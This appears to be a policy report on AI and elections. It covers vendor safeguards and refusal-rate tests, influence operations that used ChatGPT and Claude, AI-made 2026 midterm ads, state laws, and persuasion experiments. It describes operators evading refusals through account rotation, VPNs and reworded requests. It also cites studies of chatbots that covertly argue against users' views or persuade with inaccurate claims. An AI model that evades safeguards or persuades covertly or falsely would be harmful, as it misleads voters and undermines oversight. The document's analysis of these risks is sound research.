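In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 to illustrate 20 known falsehoods and got convincing videos for 16 of them. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian ballots. Twenty prompts are too few to estimate a precise failure rate, but the result shows that Sora 2 did not reliably block such videos at the time.

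ChatGPT now draws a cartoon instead of a realistic scene when someone asks for an image of election interference, or one that may discourage voting, according to OpenAI's October 2026 update on election safeguards. This leaves room for satire and makes the picture less useful as fake evidence. OpenAI also adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, which can survive a screenshot, and lets anyone check a picture for it. Bernard points out that, according to OpenAI's instructions for the checking tool, people can remove these marks. OpenAI says its detection has improved since 2024 but gives no refusal rate for its campaign rule or its image rule.

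### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports how often Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in tests. The main test used 600 prompts modelled on the way people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content or civic education material. The models were meant to refuse the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones, so the test also measured how often they wrongly refused.

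Another test simulated influence operations. A simulated user worked towards a network of fake personas or fabricated stories over several messages, as a real operator might.

| Test | Opus 4.7 responded appropriately | Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately |
|---|---|---|
| 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate | 100% | 99.8% |
| Simulated influence operations over several messages | 94% | 90% |

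The first row shows that Claude applies Anthropic's rules almost perfectly when a request's purpose is clear, but it gives little evidence about requests that hide their purpose. Testers had to recognize a prompt as harmful to put it in the harmful half, so that half could not easily include a request for a leaflet for an invented parents' group.

The second row is closer to real misuse, and its failures matter more than they seem to. If an operator can start again after each refusal, and every attempt has the same 6% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 46%. With a 10% chance per attempt, it is about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic also monitors accounts, so repeated attempts may give an operator away. The calculation shows only why a 94% pass rate would not stop a patient user without that monitoring.

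Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a multi-step influence operation without a person prompting each step. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do, only Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, explains that the test had two scenarios and 70 success criteria. Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction and was weak at managing networks of personas and coordinating content delivery.

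These capability results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has released newer models since. They also matter beyond Anthropic's customers, because an operator could do the same work with a similarly capable model from a less careful company.

Scores on the 300 legitimate prompts also depend on whose rules are applied. Anthropic counts a model as wrong if it declines ordinary campaign content. OpenAI forbids some of that content when a campaign produces it at scale, so the same answer could pass Anthropic's test and break OpenAI's rule.

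### Two customers OpenAI stopped

FiscalNote, the Washington company that wanted to connect ChatGPT to its mass-messaging service, came to OpenAI's attention through its own press release, which promised gains for "the multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry". After OpenAI objected, according to Semafor, those lines disappeared and an editor's note said customers could use ChatGPT only for grassroots advocacy campaigns. OpenAI did not object to a related product that used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on their emails. FiscalNote said it had never meant to break the rules.

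OpenAI changed how a company described its product. Semafor called this the first known case of OpenAI policing how customers advertise their use of its technology. It is less clear how much the product changed, and grassroots advocacy can include a letter-writing drive that an industry group pays for.

In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI removed the account of Delphi, a start-up, citing its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating people without their consent. Delphi had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that answered voters' questions in the voice of Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. A political action committee supporting Phillips had commissioned the chatbot.

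OpenAI's ban on Dean.Bot is the clearest case of a company enforcing a campaign rule, and it had little to do with manipulation. Dean.Bot told users that it was an AI, and its backers were public, so voters who used it knew roughly what it was and which side it was on. OpenAI may have been right to keep its tools out of campaign work while it studied their effects, but the ban stopped open persuasion.

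Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) summarises a Washington Post count of 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription this election cycle. The Post found these candidates in public spending disclosures, so OpenAI could have identified them as political customers in the same way. But OpenAI's rules allow campaigns to use ChatGPT for briefings and planning, so the company would have to look at what each account produced to tell whether a campaign had broken them.

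### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

Two days before the New Hampshire primary of 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had previously worked for Phillips's campaign, ordered the call. The campaign said it knew nothing about it.

Kramer paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter told NBC News that he had cloned the voice with ElevenLabs software in less than 20 minutes for about a dollar. Carpenter said he had not known how Kramer would distribute the recording. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, but voters had already heard the message.

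A customer-category restriction would not have applied in this case, because the account belonged to a magician and the political consultant was acting through him. A block on cloning a sitting president's voice could have worked, because it would have applied no matter who made the request.

Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay the FCC $1 million. The next month the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying caller ID, because the calls appeared to come from a number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Falsifying caller ID is an offence whether or not a call uses AI or concerns politics, so Kramer could have faced the same fine if he had used a human impressionist.

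New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. He admitted ordering the call and said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. His defence argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party had not approved its date. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all counts. The deepfake led to large civil penalties but no criminal conviction, even though investigators knew who had ordered it, who had made it and which company had carried it.

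### The reach of covert operations

OpenAI closed the accounts of the Russian and Iranian operators in its October 2026 report for covert deception, not for being political customers. It also estimated the reach of the two campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 to 6.

OpenAI gives its lowest ratings to operations whose content stays within their own accounts. Higher ratings require signs that the content has reached real communities, news media or public figures. Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above 2 (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, 2026). The company gave the Russian operation a 5, its highest rating so far. It gave the Iranian articles a 4 and the Iranian group's social media comments a 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front"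 Influence Operations* (2026).

The Russian rating is based largely on one episode. The operators' internal reports claimed that they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR found a Peruvian news report confirming that one school had held such an event. A Polish news story about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. In Bolivia, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, which the government denied.

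A rating of 5 means that a public figure reacted, not that many people changed their minds. An official denial can even be a sign that the authorities contained a rumour. OpenAI also warned that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so it could not rely on their claims of success.

The Iranian articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Antoniuk. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the stories often drew few comments or reactions. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the writers produce English convincing enough for legitimate outlets, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. If he is right, the ban took away a useful tool, but by then the group had been publishing for more than a year.

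Reach ratings can also turn out to be wrong. In 2024 OpenAI gave a 3 to the Russian campaign it calls "Stop News", largely because the campaign seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that later research by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, and others indicated that the partnerships were probably fictional. After the campaign returned, its YouTube channel got about 255,000 views on 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared or cited the videos elsewhere.

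### Influence for sale

Firms that sell manipulation to others may be the hardest political customers to recognise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) traces one operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Its account used Claude to write or rewrite articles for about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and its politics varied by country, apparently to suit whoever was paying. Anthropic rated its reach at 2.

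Anthropic linked another operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform combined census and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies with about 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site. Anthropic also rated this operation a 2. Both firms could have truthfully described themselves as businesses rather than parties, candidates or campaigns.

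The table shows who was behind five of these accounts or products, and what exposed them.

| Case | Who held the account | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| FiscalNote | A Washington data company | Its own press release |
| Dean.Bot | A chatbot start-up | A public launch in the candidate's name |
| Fake Biden call | A magician | Voters who received the call |
| 70 fake news sites | A French advertising agency | Anthropic's investigations, helped by near-identical articles published within three minutes |
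| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking local coordinator | A tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group |

In these cases, the companies acted on public claims, patterns of behaviour, complaints or tips rather than a customer's declared category, and usually after the user had made the material. The Russian operators in Latin America wrote their reports to superiors in ChatGPT, which provided much of the evidence against them. Linvill thinks this shortcut helped get them caught.

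### Why published cases mislead about the total

Anthropic states that the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse, so their average reach is a poor guide to that of ordinary misuse. The sample probably also leaves out careful operators, because people who describe their employer to a chatbot are easier to catch than people who ask only for a paragraph in Spanish.

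Companies also differ in what they publish. OpenAI has described 30 covert operations in two and a half years. Bernard found that a recent Google bulletin on influence operations mentioned no campaign that had used Google's own generative AI. There may have been none, or Google may have missed them or left them out. Companies may also prefer some stories to others, a point CyberScoop made about an OpenAI report in June 2026 on China-linked accounts that joined the American debate over data centres, which OpenAI wants to build. OpenAI did not claim in the report that foreign propaganda was driving opposition to data centres, and it rated the campaigns only 1 and 2.

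The ratings are also hard to compare across companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes level 3 as activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching authentic audiences. Anthropic rated a Bangladeshi fake-news operation level 3 although it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them.

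### Whether refusals and bans raise costs

Refusals and bans can still slow operators down, and Anthropic's September cases offer some evidence that they do. The Bangladeshi operator had to rotate through 29 Claude accounts, and Iranian propagandists needed VPNs and foreign phone numbers to register. Each workaround takes time and leaves traces that investigators can use.

Refusals sometimes changed what an operator produced. The Russian coordinator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he switched to unnamed sources. The story was still propaganda, but it no longer put named people in danger. When Claude refused requests from the Malaysian platform's builders, they negotiated milder wording and went on building the same system. Refusals seem to limit harm more when the words themselves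 are harmful than when the same software or text could serve an honest purpose.

It is harder to credit enforcement with limiting how many people these operations reach. Anthropic says it stopped the French network before it could build a real following, but it also observes that most influence operations never find one. In its September report, the operations with the widest genuine reach were run by state media, which already had radio frequencies, television channels and staff. Losing Claude would slow those newsrooms, but they could still broadcast.

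Bans may also send operators to competitors. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding operators who used several companies' models, including the returning "Stop News" group. To estimate how much a ban hinders operators, a company would need to record how long they take to reappear and how much they produce afterward. Anthropic already shares the domains and account details it finds with other companies, which makes this tracking possible.

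## AI-made ads in the 2026 US midterm elections

Most sponsors of AI-made ads in the 2026 midterm elections were candidates, parties and political groups that advertised under their own names. An AI company could have recognised them easily, unlike covert operators, who hide from such companies because exposure would end their work. A restriction also works only if blocked customers have no close substitute for the tool, and these ads are mostly evidence about that condition.

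### Counting the ads

The main figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks political advertising. On 28 May, the group reported 33 ads that sponsors had made or altered with AI during the election cycle, and put spending on showing them at $19.7 million (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). Twenty of the 33 had first run since the start of April. On 4 September, the group's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) raised the count to 164.

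By 11 October the total was 220 ads and more than $137 million. The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the final figure at $187 million, more than 3,000 times that of 2024. Deck was summarising a story from Poynter, a journalism institute, and does not say who compiled the figure. It probably comes from the same project, because the ratio fits Wesleyan's 2024 figure.

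| Count | Ads | Spending | Share of ads from Republican sponsors | Share of ads with no AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 81% | 73% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | 90%, but see below | Not given |

The 90% in the last row is probably a share of spending, although Deck gives it as a share of ads. For the Republican share of ads to rise from 81% to 90% in three weeks, sponsors would have had to add about 200 ads, all Republican. The Republican share of spending was already 88% in October, so a rise to 90% would be small.

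The Wesleyan researchers find AI ads through reports by news outlets and by AdImpact, a company that monitors political advertising, and by searching for ads that carry an AI label. Their coders also flag ads that look AI-made, which the team then checks. AdImpact estimates how much the sponsor spent on showing each ad.

This method finds AI use that people can see or that a sponsor admits. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said it catches obvious deepfakes, such as an ad in the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. It misses subtler uses, and a chatbot's work on a script can't be seen on screen, so the count of ads is certainly too low.

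The dollar figures are harder to interpret because they measure spending on showing ads, not making them, and include the full amount even if AI made only part of an ad. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg (2026) notes that uses range from replacing stock footage of a handshake to generating a candidate's likeness. The total does not separate spending on ads with an AI-made handshake from spending on ads with a fake speech.

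Some of the growth during 2026 also reflects a more thorough search, because the coders had only started work in May. But that can hardly explain a rise from under $50,000 to $187 million. Even so, AI ads remained a small part of the campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put all ad spending for the cycle above $7 billion in late October, and AdImpact estimated more than $10 billion. On either figure, less than 3% of the money went to ads that researchers had identified as AI-made.

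### Parties and labels

In the October count, Democratic sponsors paid for 12% of the ads, and independents and issue groups paid for the other non-Republican ads. Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republicans use AI more because leaders such as President Trump have praised the technology, so Republican voters are less likely to object. The method may exaggerate the gap, because a party that used AI mainly for scripts and data would barely appear in the count. But it probably does not create the gap, since more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day in a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants.

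The share of identified AI-made ads that carried an AI label fell from 48% in May to 27% in October. Sponsors may have become less willing to admit using AI, but the May figure was probably too high, because searches for labels find only labelled ads and the coders who could spot the others had barely started work. The true share is probably below 27%, because the ads that everyone missed are unlikely to have had a label. Only eight or nine of the 56 ads that the project added between September and October had one. In September, unlabelled ads made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending.

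None of these figures measures political manipulation. The Wesleyan totals combine obvious cartoons with lifelike videos of candidates speaking at events that never happened, which viewers could mistake for recordings. The Texas Tribune (2026) reviewed Facebook and YouTube ads from the Texas primaries and found AI cartoons among them, including one from Senator John Cornyn's campaign that turned a Democrat into a vampire called "Taxula".

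### The AI versions of James Talarico

Some of the best-documented fakes came from the Texas Senate race. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. He won, but one result is not enough to tell whether the ads reduced his vote.

In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, published an AI-made video of a lifelike Talarico reading aloud from his posts on X. He wrote the posts but never gave the reading.

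In June, the conservative non-profit Citizens for Sanity released six AI ads over several days. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, compared them with what Talarico had said. One ad showed him in a dress, singing about changing the gender of "all your offspring" in a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. Talarico had said that week that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another ad showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border while men with guns and tattoos cheered. He had once proposed a "giant welcome mat" with a lock on the door, but the ad left out the lock.

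The third sponsor was the campaign of his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, describes an ad in which Talarico sits at a desk and rewrites the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders. He begins with a pen and ends by drawing his own crowned face in crayon across an open Bible. After 20 seconds, this text appears at the bottom of the screen: "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." Dale Leal says the ad quotes remarks that Talarico had made, while Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Both could be right if the campaign invented the scene and the speech around real remarks.

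By this report's definition, the Citizens for Sanity ads come closest to manipulation because they used his likeness to misrepresent his positions. The Paxton ad is harder to judge. Its scene is absurd and it carried a label, but a viewer who stopped watching after 15 seconds would have seen a realistic Talarico and no label.

All three sponsors were clearly political, but not all were candidates or parties. Between 8 and 27 September, Paxton's campaign spent almost nothing on ads, and outside groups paid for 82.5% of the more than $112 million of advertising in the race, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). A customer-category restriction that covered only candidates and parties would not have applied to the groups that paid for most of that advertising.

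### Which tools made the ads

Wesleyan's counts do not show which tool made each ad. The Texas Tribune asked the campaigns of Paxton, Cornyn and Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat in the Senate primary, how they had made their ads, but none explained.

The few AI tools identified appear to be Google's. In June the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, posted an image of what looked like a female version of Talarico. A check with Gemini, Google's chatbot, indicated that Google's AI had made or edited most or all of it. Gemini gave the same result for the last shot of an ad by Crockett, in which dozens of supporters surround her. The shot may have misled viewers about the size of her following, though it attacked nobody. Two images are weak evidence of market share, especially as Gemini can presumably recognise Google's output more easily than a competitor's.

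Google's keyword block covered only its image tools for advertisers, and the company's limits on general image generators are unclear, so neither image clearly broke a rule. OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging did not expressly include images and video until October 2026, after many of the 220 ads had run, and it may not apply to someone who makes only one video. The published rules therefore did not clearly prohibit most of these ads.

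Meta's restriction was even less of an obstacle, because the tools it covered in 2023 were too limited to fake a candidate's speech. It also did not stop AI ads from running on Meta's own services, and the six Citizens for Sanity ads received about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook.

Much of the money also went to media Meta does not control. The AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project identified ran on broadcast television and streaming services as well as online. Digital ads on Meta, Google, Snapchat and X together accounted for less than half of the $2.2 billion in total campaign ad spending that the project had counted by June. If spending on AI ads followed the same pattern, most of it went to television and streaming, where a ban on tools inside Meta's ad-buying software had no effect.

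Barring openly political buyers from one company's tools did not keep them from making AI ads. Nobody has recorded which campaigns wanted Meta's tools and could not get them, and Meta may have lifted the bar before 2026. Access may still matter. Adrian Shelley of the consumer group Public Citizen told Tuquero that fakes like these once required a film studio, and that few candidates would have gone to the trouble. If every capable video generator refused to depict real candidates, there would presumably be fewer such ads, but that would be an industry-wide content rule, not a restriction on one company's customers.

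### Why there were so few in 2024

Meta's ban and OpenAI's campaign rule were in force in 2024, when Wesleyan found almost no AI ads. The rules don't necessarily explain that finding, because campaigns could easily get the technology elsewhere, as the fake Biden call that January showed.

Fear of a bad reaction is a better explanation. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group in Washington, published a study in November 2025 on the first use of generative AI in American campaigns. According to Tuquero, the study found that campaigns were wary of the technology because they expected the press and the public to respond badly. Ridout thinks campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about ethics and about how their own voters will see it. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center, believes the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery has since made such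 imagery seem normal.

The consultants' survey supports this account. The share of political professionals using AI at work at least once a week rose from 59% in 2025 to 83% in 2026. Consultants used it to draft scripts, analyse data and write fundraising emails, which voters would not recognise as AI. This is what one would expect if professionals had access but were nervous about being seen to use it. But the survey provides no direct evidence about 2024, and a trade body's respondents may be keener on new tools than the average campaign.

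Quality probably mattered too. Greenwood attributes part of the growth to tools that have become more plentiful, precise and easy to use. A consultant who said in 2024 that AI video was too risky may also have thought it looked bad. Neither of these reasons for avoiding AI video depends on a company refusing a customer.

Voters have not obviously become more tolerant. In a poll by the consultants' foundation in October 2026, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to show an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% said the same of an AI voice that sounded like the campaign's own candidate. Sponsors made such ads anyway, so public disapproval seems to restrain them only when they expect it to hurt them. After heavy losses in November, Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try.

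### State laws on AI in political ads

Most state laws on AI in elections regulate content, so they can cover a television ad that no AI company or social network ever sees. Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections by the end of 2024 (Tuquero, 2024, *'Not the AI election'*). By October 2026, Greenwood counted 30 states that required some kind of AI disclaimer on political ads. There is still no federal requirement, since the 2024 proposals were not adopted.

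Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blame this patchwork of state laws for the many unlabelled ads. The low share of labelled ads does not prove that sponsors ignored the laws, because the 220 ads ran across 34 states and the laws differ in what they cover and when they apply. Many of the early laws applied only close to an election. Measuring compliance would mean comparing ads in states that require a label with ads in states that do not, and the published counts do not separate the two.

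Texas bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, and a violation is a misdemeanour. The Citizens for Sanity ads came out in June, months before that window. Zelly Martin, who studies communication at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that much of the damage is already done by the time the ban applies. Whether the ban covered the Paxton ad would depend partly on when the campaign last published it. A separate bill to require disclosure in political ads that use AI passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate, so Paxton's campaign had no general state duty to add its notice. It may have added one because online platforms require it.

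The laws also face a constitutional problem because they regulate political speech. The Express Tribune (2026) described them as largely untested, but a court has ruled on California's ban on deceptive election media. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case brought by the maker of a parody video about Kamala Harris, a federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 on free speech grounds. A labeling requirement may survive more easily than a ban, since the Supreme Court upheld sponsor disclaimers in *Citizens United*. But an AI label is about the message itself rather than who paid for it, and a sponsor could argue that the state should not be allowed to require a warning on satire.

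## Experiments on whether ads and AI persuasion move voters

Tool restrictions, platform bans and laws on AI in political ads all rest on the assumption that the ads change what voters think or do. If ads have little effect, even a perfect restriction on the tools that make them would achieve little. Researchers have tested this by randomly choosing who sees political ads, who reads an AI-written message and who talks to a persuasive chatbot. Most of these experiments measure attitudes minutes after exposure, not votes, and most test open persuasion rather than manipulation.

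### Removing political ads before the 2020 election

The most direct test is an experiment that academics ran with Meta before the 2020 US presidential election, described in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026). It covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. From 24 September to 3 November, Meta showed randomly chosen users other ads in place of political ones. Another group on Facebook lost only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters. A control group saw the usual ads. Participants knew that researchers might change their feeds, but not that the study concerned ads.

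The control group on Facebook saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Half of its members saw about nine or fewer, and the top 1% saw at least 175.

The researchers chose nine main outcomes in advance and found no detectable effect on any of them. One was engagement with political posts on the platform, and the table gives the largest effects consistent with the results for the other eight. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than other participants on political knowledge.

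| Outcome | Effects larger than this are unlikely |
|---|---|
| Political knowledge, hostility to the other party, agreement with one's own party on issues, trust in elections, political participation | 0.043 standard deviations |
| Opinion of Donald Trump | 0.024 standard deviations |
| Turnout, as participants reported it | 0.69 percentage points |
| Vote choice, from −1 for Biden to 1 for Trump | 0.027, or 2.7 points in the margin between them |

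Two results looked statistically significant until the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. Users who saw no political ads engaged slightly more with political posts. Those who lost only the list-targeted ads were slightly more likely to vote for Trump, but removing all political ads had no such effect, so Allcott and colleagues treat the result as due to chance.

One reason for the small effects is that few ads tried to change anyone's vote. About 46% of the presidential ads that the control group saw asked for donations, and 26% tried to persuade. Campaigns showed their ads mainly to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer ads than decided voters did.

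### What the null result leaves open

A shift of 2.7 points in the margin would decide many close races, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect that matters. Meta removed both sides' ads, so their effects could also have cancelled out. To address this, the researchers relied on the fact that people mostly saw their own party's ads. They estimated that a party's ads gained it about two net votes per 100 users, with a range from −0.2 to 4.2. Their results are consistent with anything from no gain to 30 net votes per $1,000 spent. An earlier study estimated that television ads gained about six net votes per $1,000.

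The result also comes from the last weeks of a presidential race, when most people had already decided. Perault and Brennen (2023) suggest in *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI* that AI ads may have more effect in smaller races. Allcott and colleagues point to evidence of larger effects earlier in a campaign and in less polarised elections.

The experiment provides even less evidence about deceptive ads, because it removed them together with honest ones and the average effect mostly reflects ordinary fundraising ads. If an ad with a false election date reached 1% of users and kept one in ten of them from voting, turnout would fall by 0.1 percentage points, too little for the study to detect. The study also relied on Meta's classifiers to identify political ads, so undeclared ads that the classifiers missed stayed in the feeds of users who were supposed to see none.

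Ads that discourage people from voting are a particular worry. The researchers found no significant difference in effects for Black and Hispanic users or for undecided voters. But their estimates from official voting records were less precise than those from survey answers, and are compatible with the ads having raised turnout by 1.3 percentage points or lowered it by 3.2.

Denying campaigns an AI tool would probably achieve less than removing their ads, because a blocked campaign can still run ads made by people. Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for progressive campaigns, compared ads from teams with and without AI. According to the American Association of Political Consultants, teams that knew how to use AI made ads just as persuasive as those of human-only teams. If that holds generally, losing the tool would make ads more expensive to produce but no less persuasive. Campaigns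 might then run fewer ads, which the 2020 results suggest would change few votes on average.

### AI-written messages and targeting

Some AI restrictions stem from the fear that a model could write a different message for every voter. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. The model wrote messages of about 200 words on four policy issues while each participant waited. Some messages were tailored using up to nine facts about the reader, such as age or party, some were tailored to the wrong facts, and some were not tailored at all.

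The untailored messages moved opinion by an average of 6.2 percentage points, correctly tailored ones by 4.8, and wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The gap between the first two could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not reliably make its messages more persuasive. The researchers tested one model with one style of instruction, and in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they agreed with critics that their results do not prove AI cannot personalise persuasion.

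Some smaller studies do find a gain from personalization. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political ads worked better when they matched the reader's personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that this advantage persisted even when the ads carried pop-up warnings. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI messages that matched their ideology as more persuasive. They were also willing to give slightly more to the politician who used them, about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation of difference in ideology.

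The largest study suggests that personalising political arguments makes them slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Personalising the argument added 0.43 percentage points, compared with an effect of about 8.3 points when the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as it could. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

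These results weaken one argument for bans on tailored campaign messages, such as OpenAI's, because a good generic message has most of the effect of a tailored one. But tailoring also lets a campaign make promises to one group that it hides from another, and none of these experiments tested that.

### Conversations with a chatbot

Conversation adds much more to persuasion than tailoring does. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. About 40% of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

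Chatbots can also shift support for candidates. In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,000 US adults talked to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and their preferences moved by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was substantially more than he would expect from video ads. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear (Nature Asia, 2025).

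*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a typed conversation.

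The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Debaters who returned for eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not improve significantly. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

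Making more claims was associated with more persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their conversation partner had lied. A campaign could therefore gain from a chatbot that makes things up, and the people talking to it would probably not notice.

The study's final experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, though neither result is about voting.

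Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

Reaching voters is the harder problem for a campaign, because the conversations in the study lasted a median of 14 minutes and the researchers paid people to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a paid chatbot conversation costs about $2.39 and that a human-made video ad costs $100 per voter persuaded, assuming the ad is only 1% as effective in real life as in a survey. If one paid conversation in 50 changed a vote, each vote would cost about $120, so chatbots would have no clear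 price advantage over video.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The owner of a chatbot that people already use could try to influence them without having to recruit anyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how far such an owner could influence users without telling them. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

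For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and at the end, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each user's view.

The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical ballot measure. Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted support for it by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the open conversation shifted support by 21 points.

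The chatbot using the hidden approach raised basic income in only about 3.4% of its more than 92,000 conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. The researchers had already added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who heard the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

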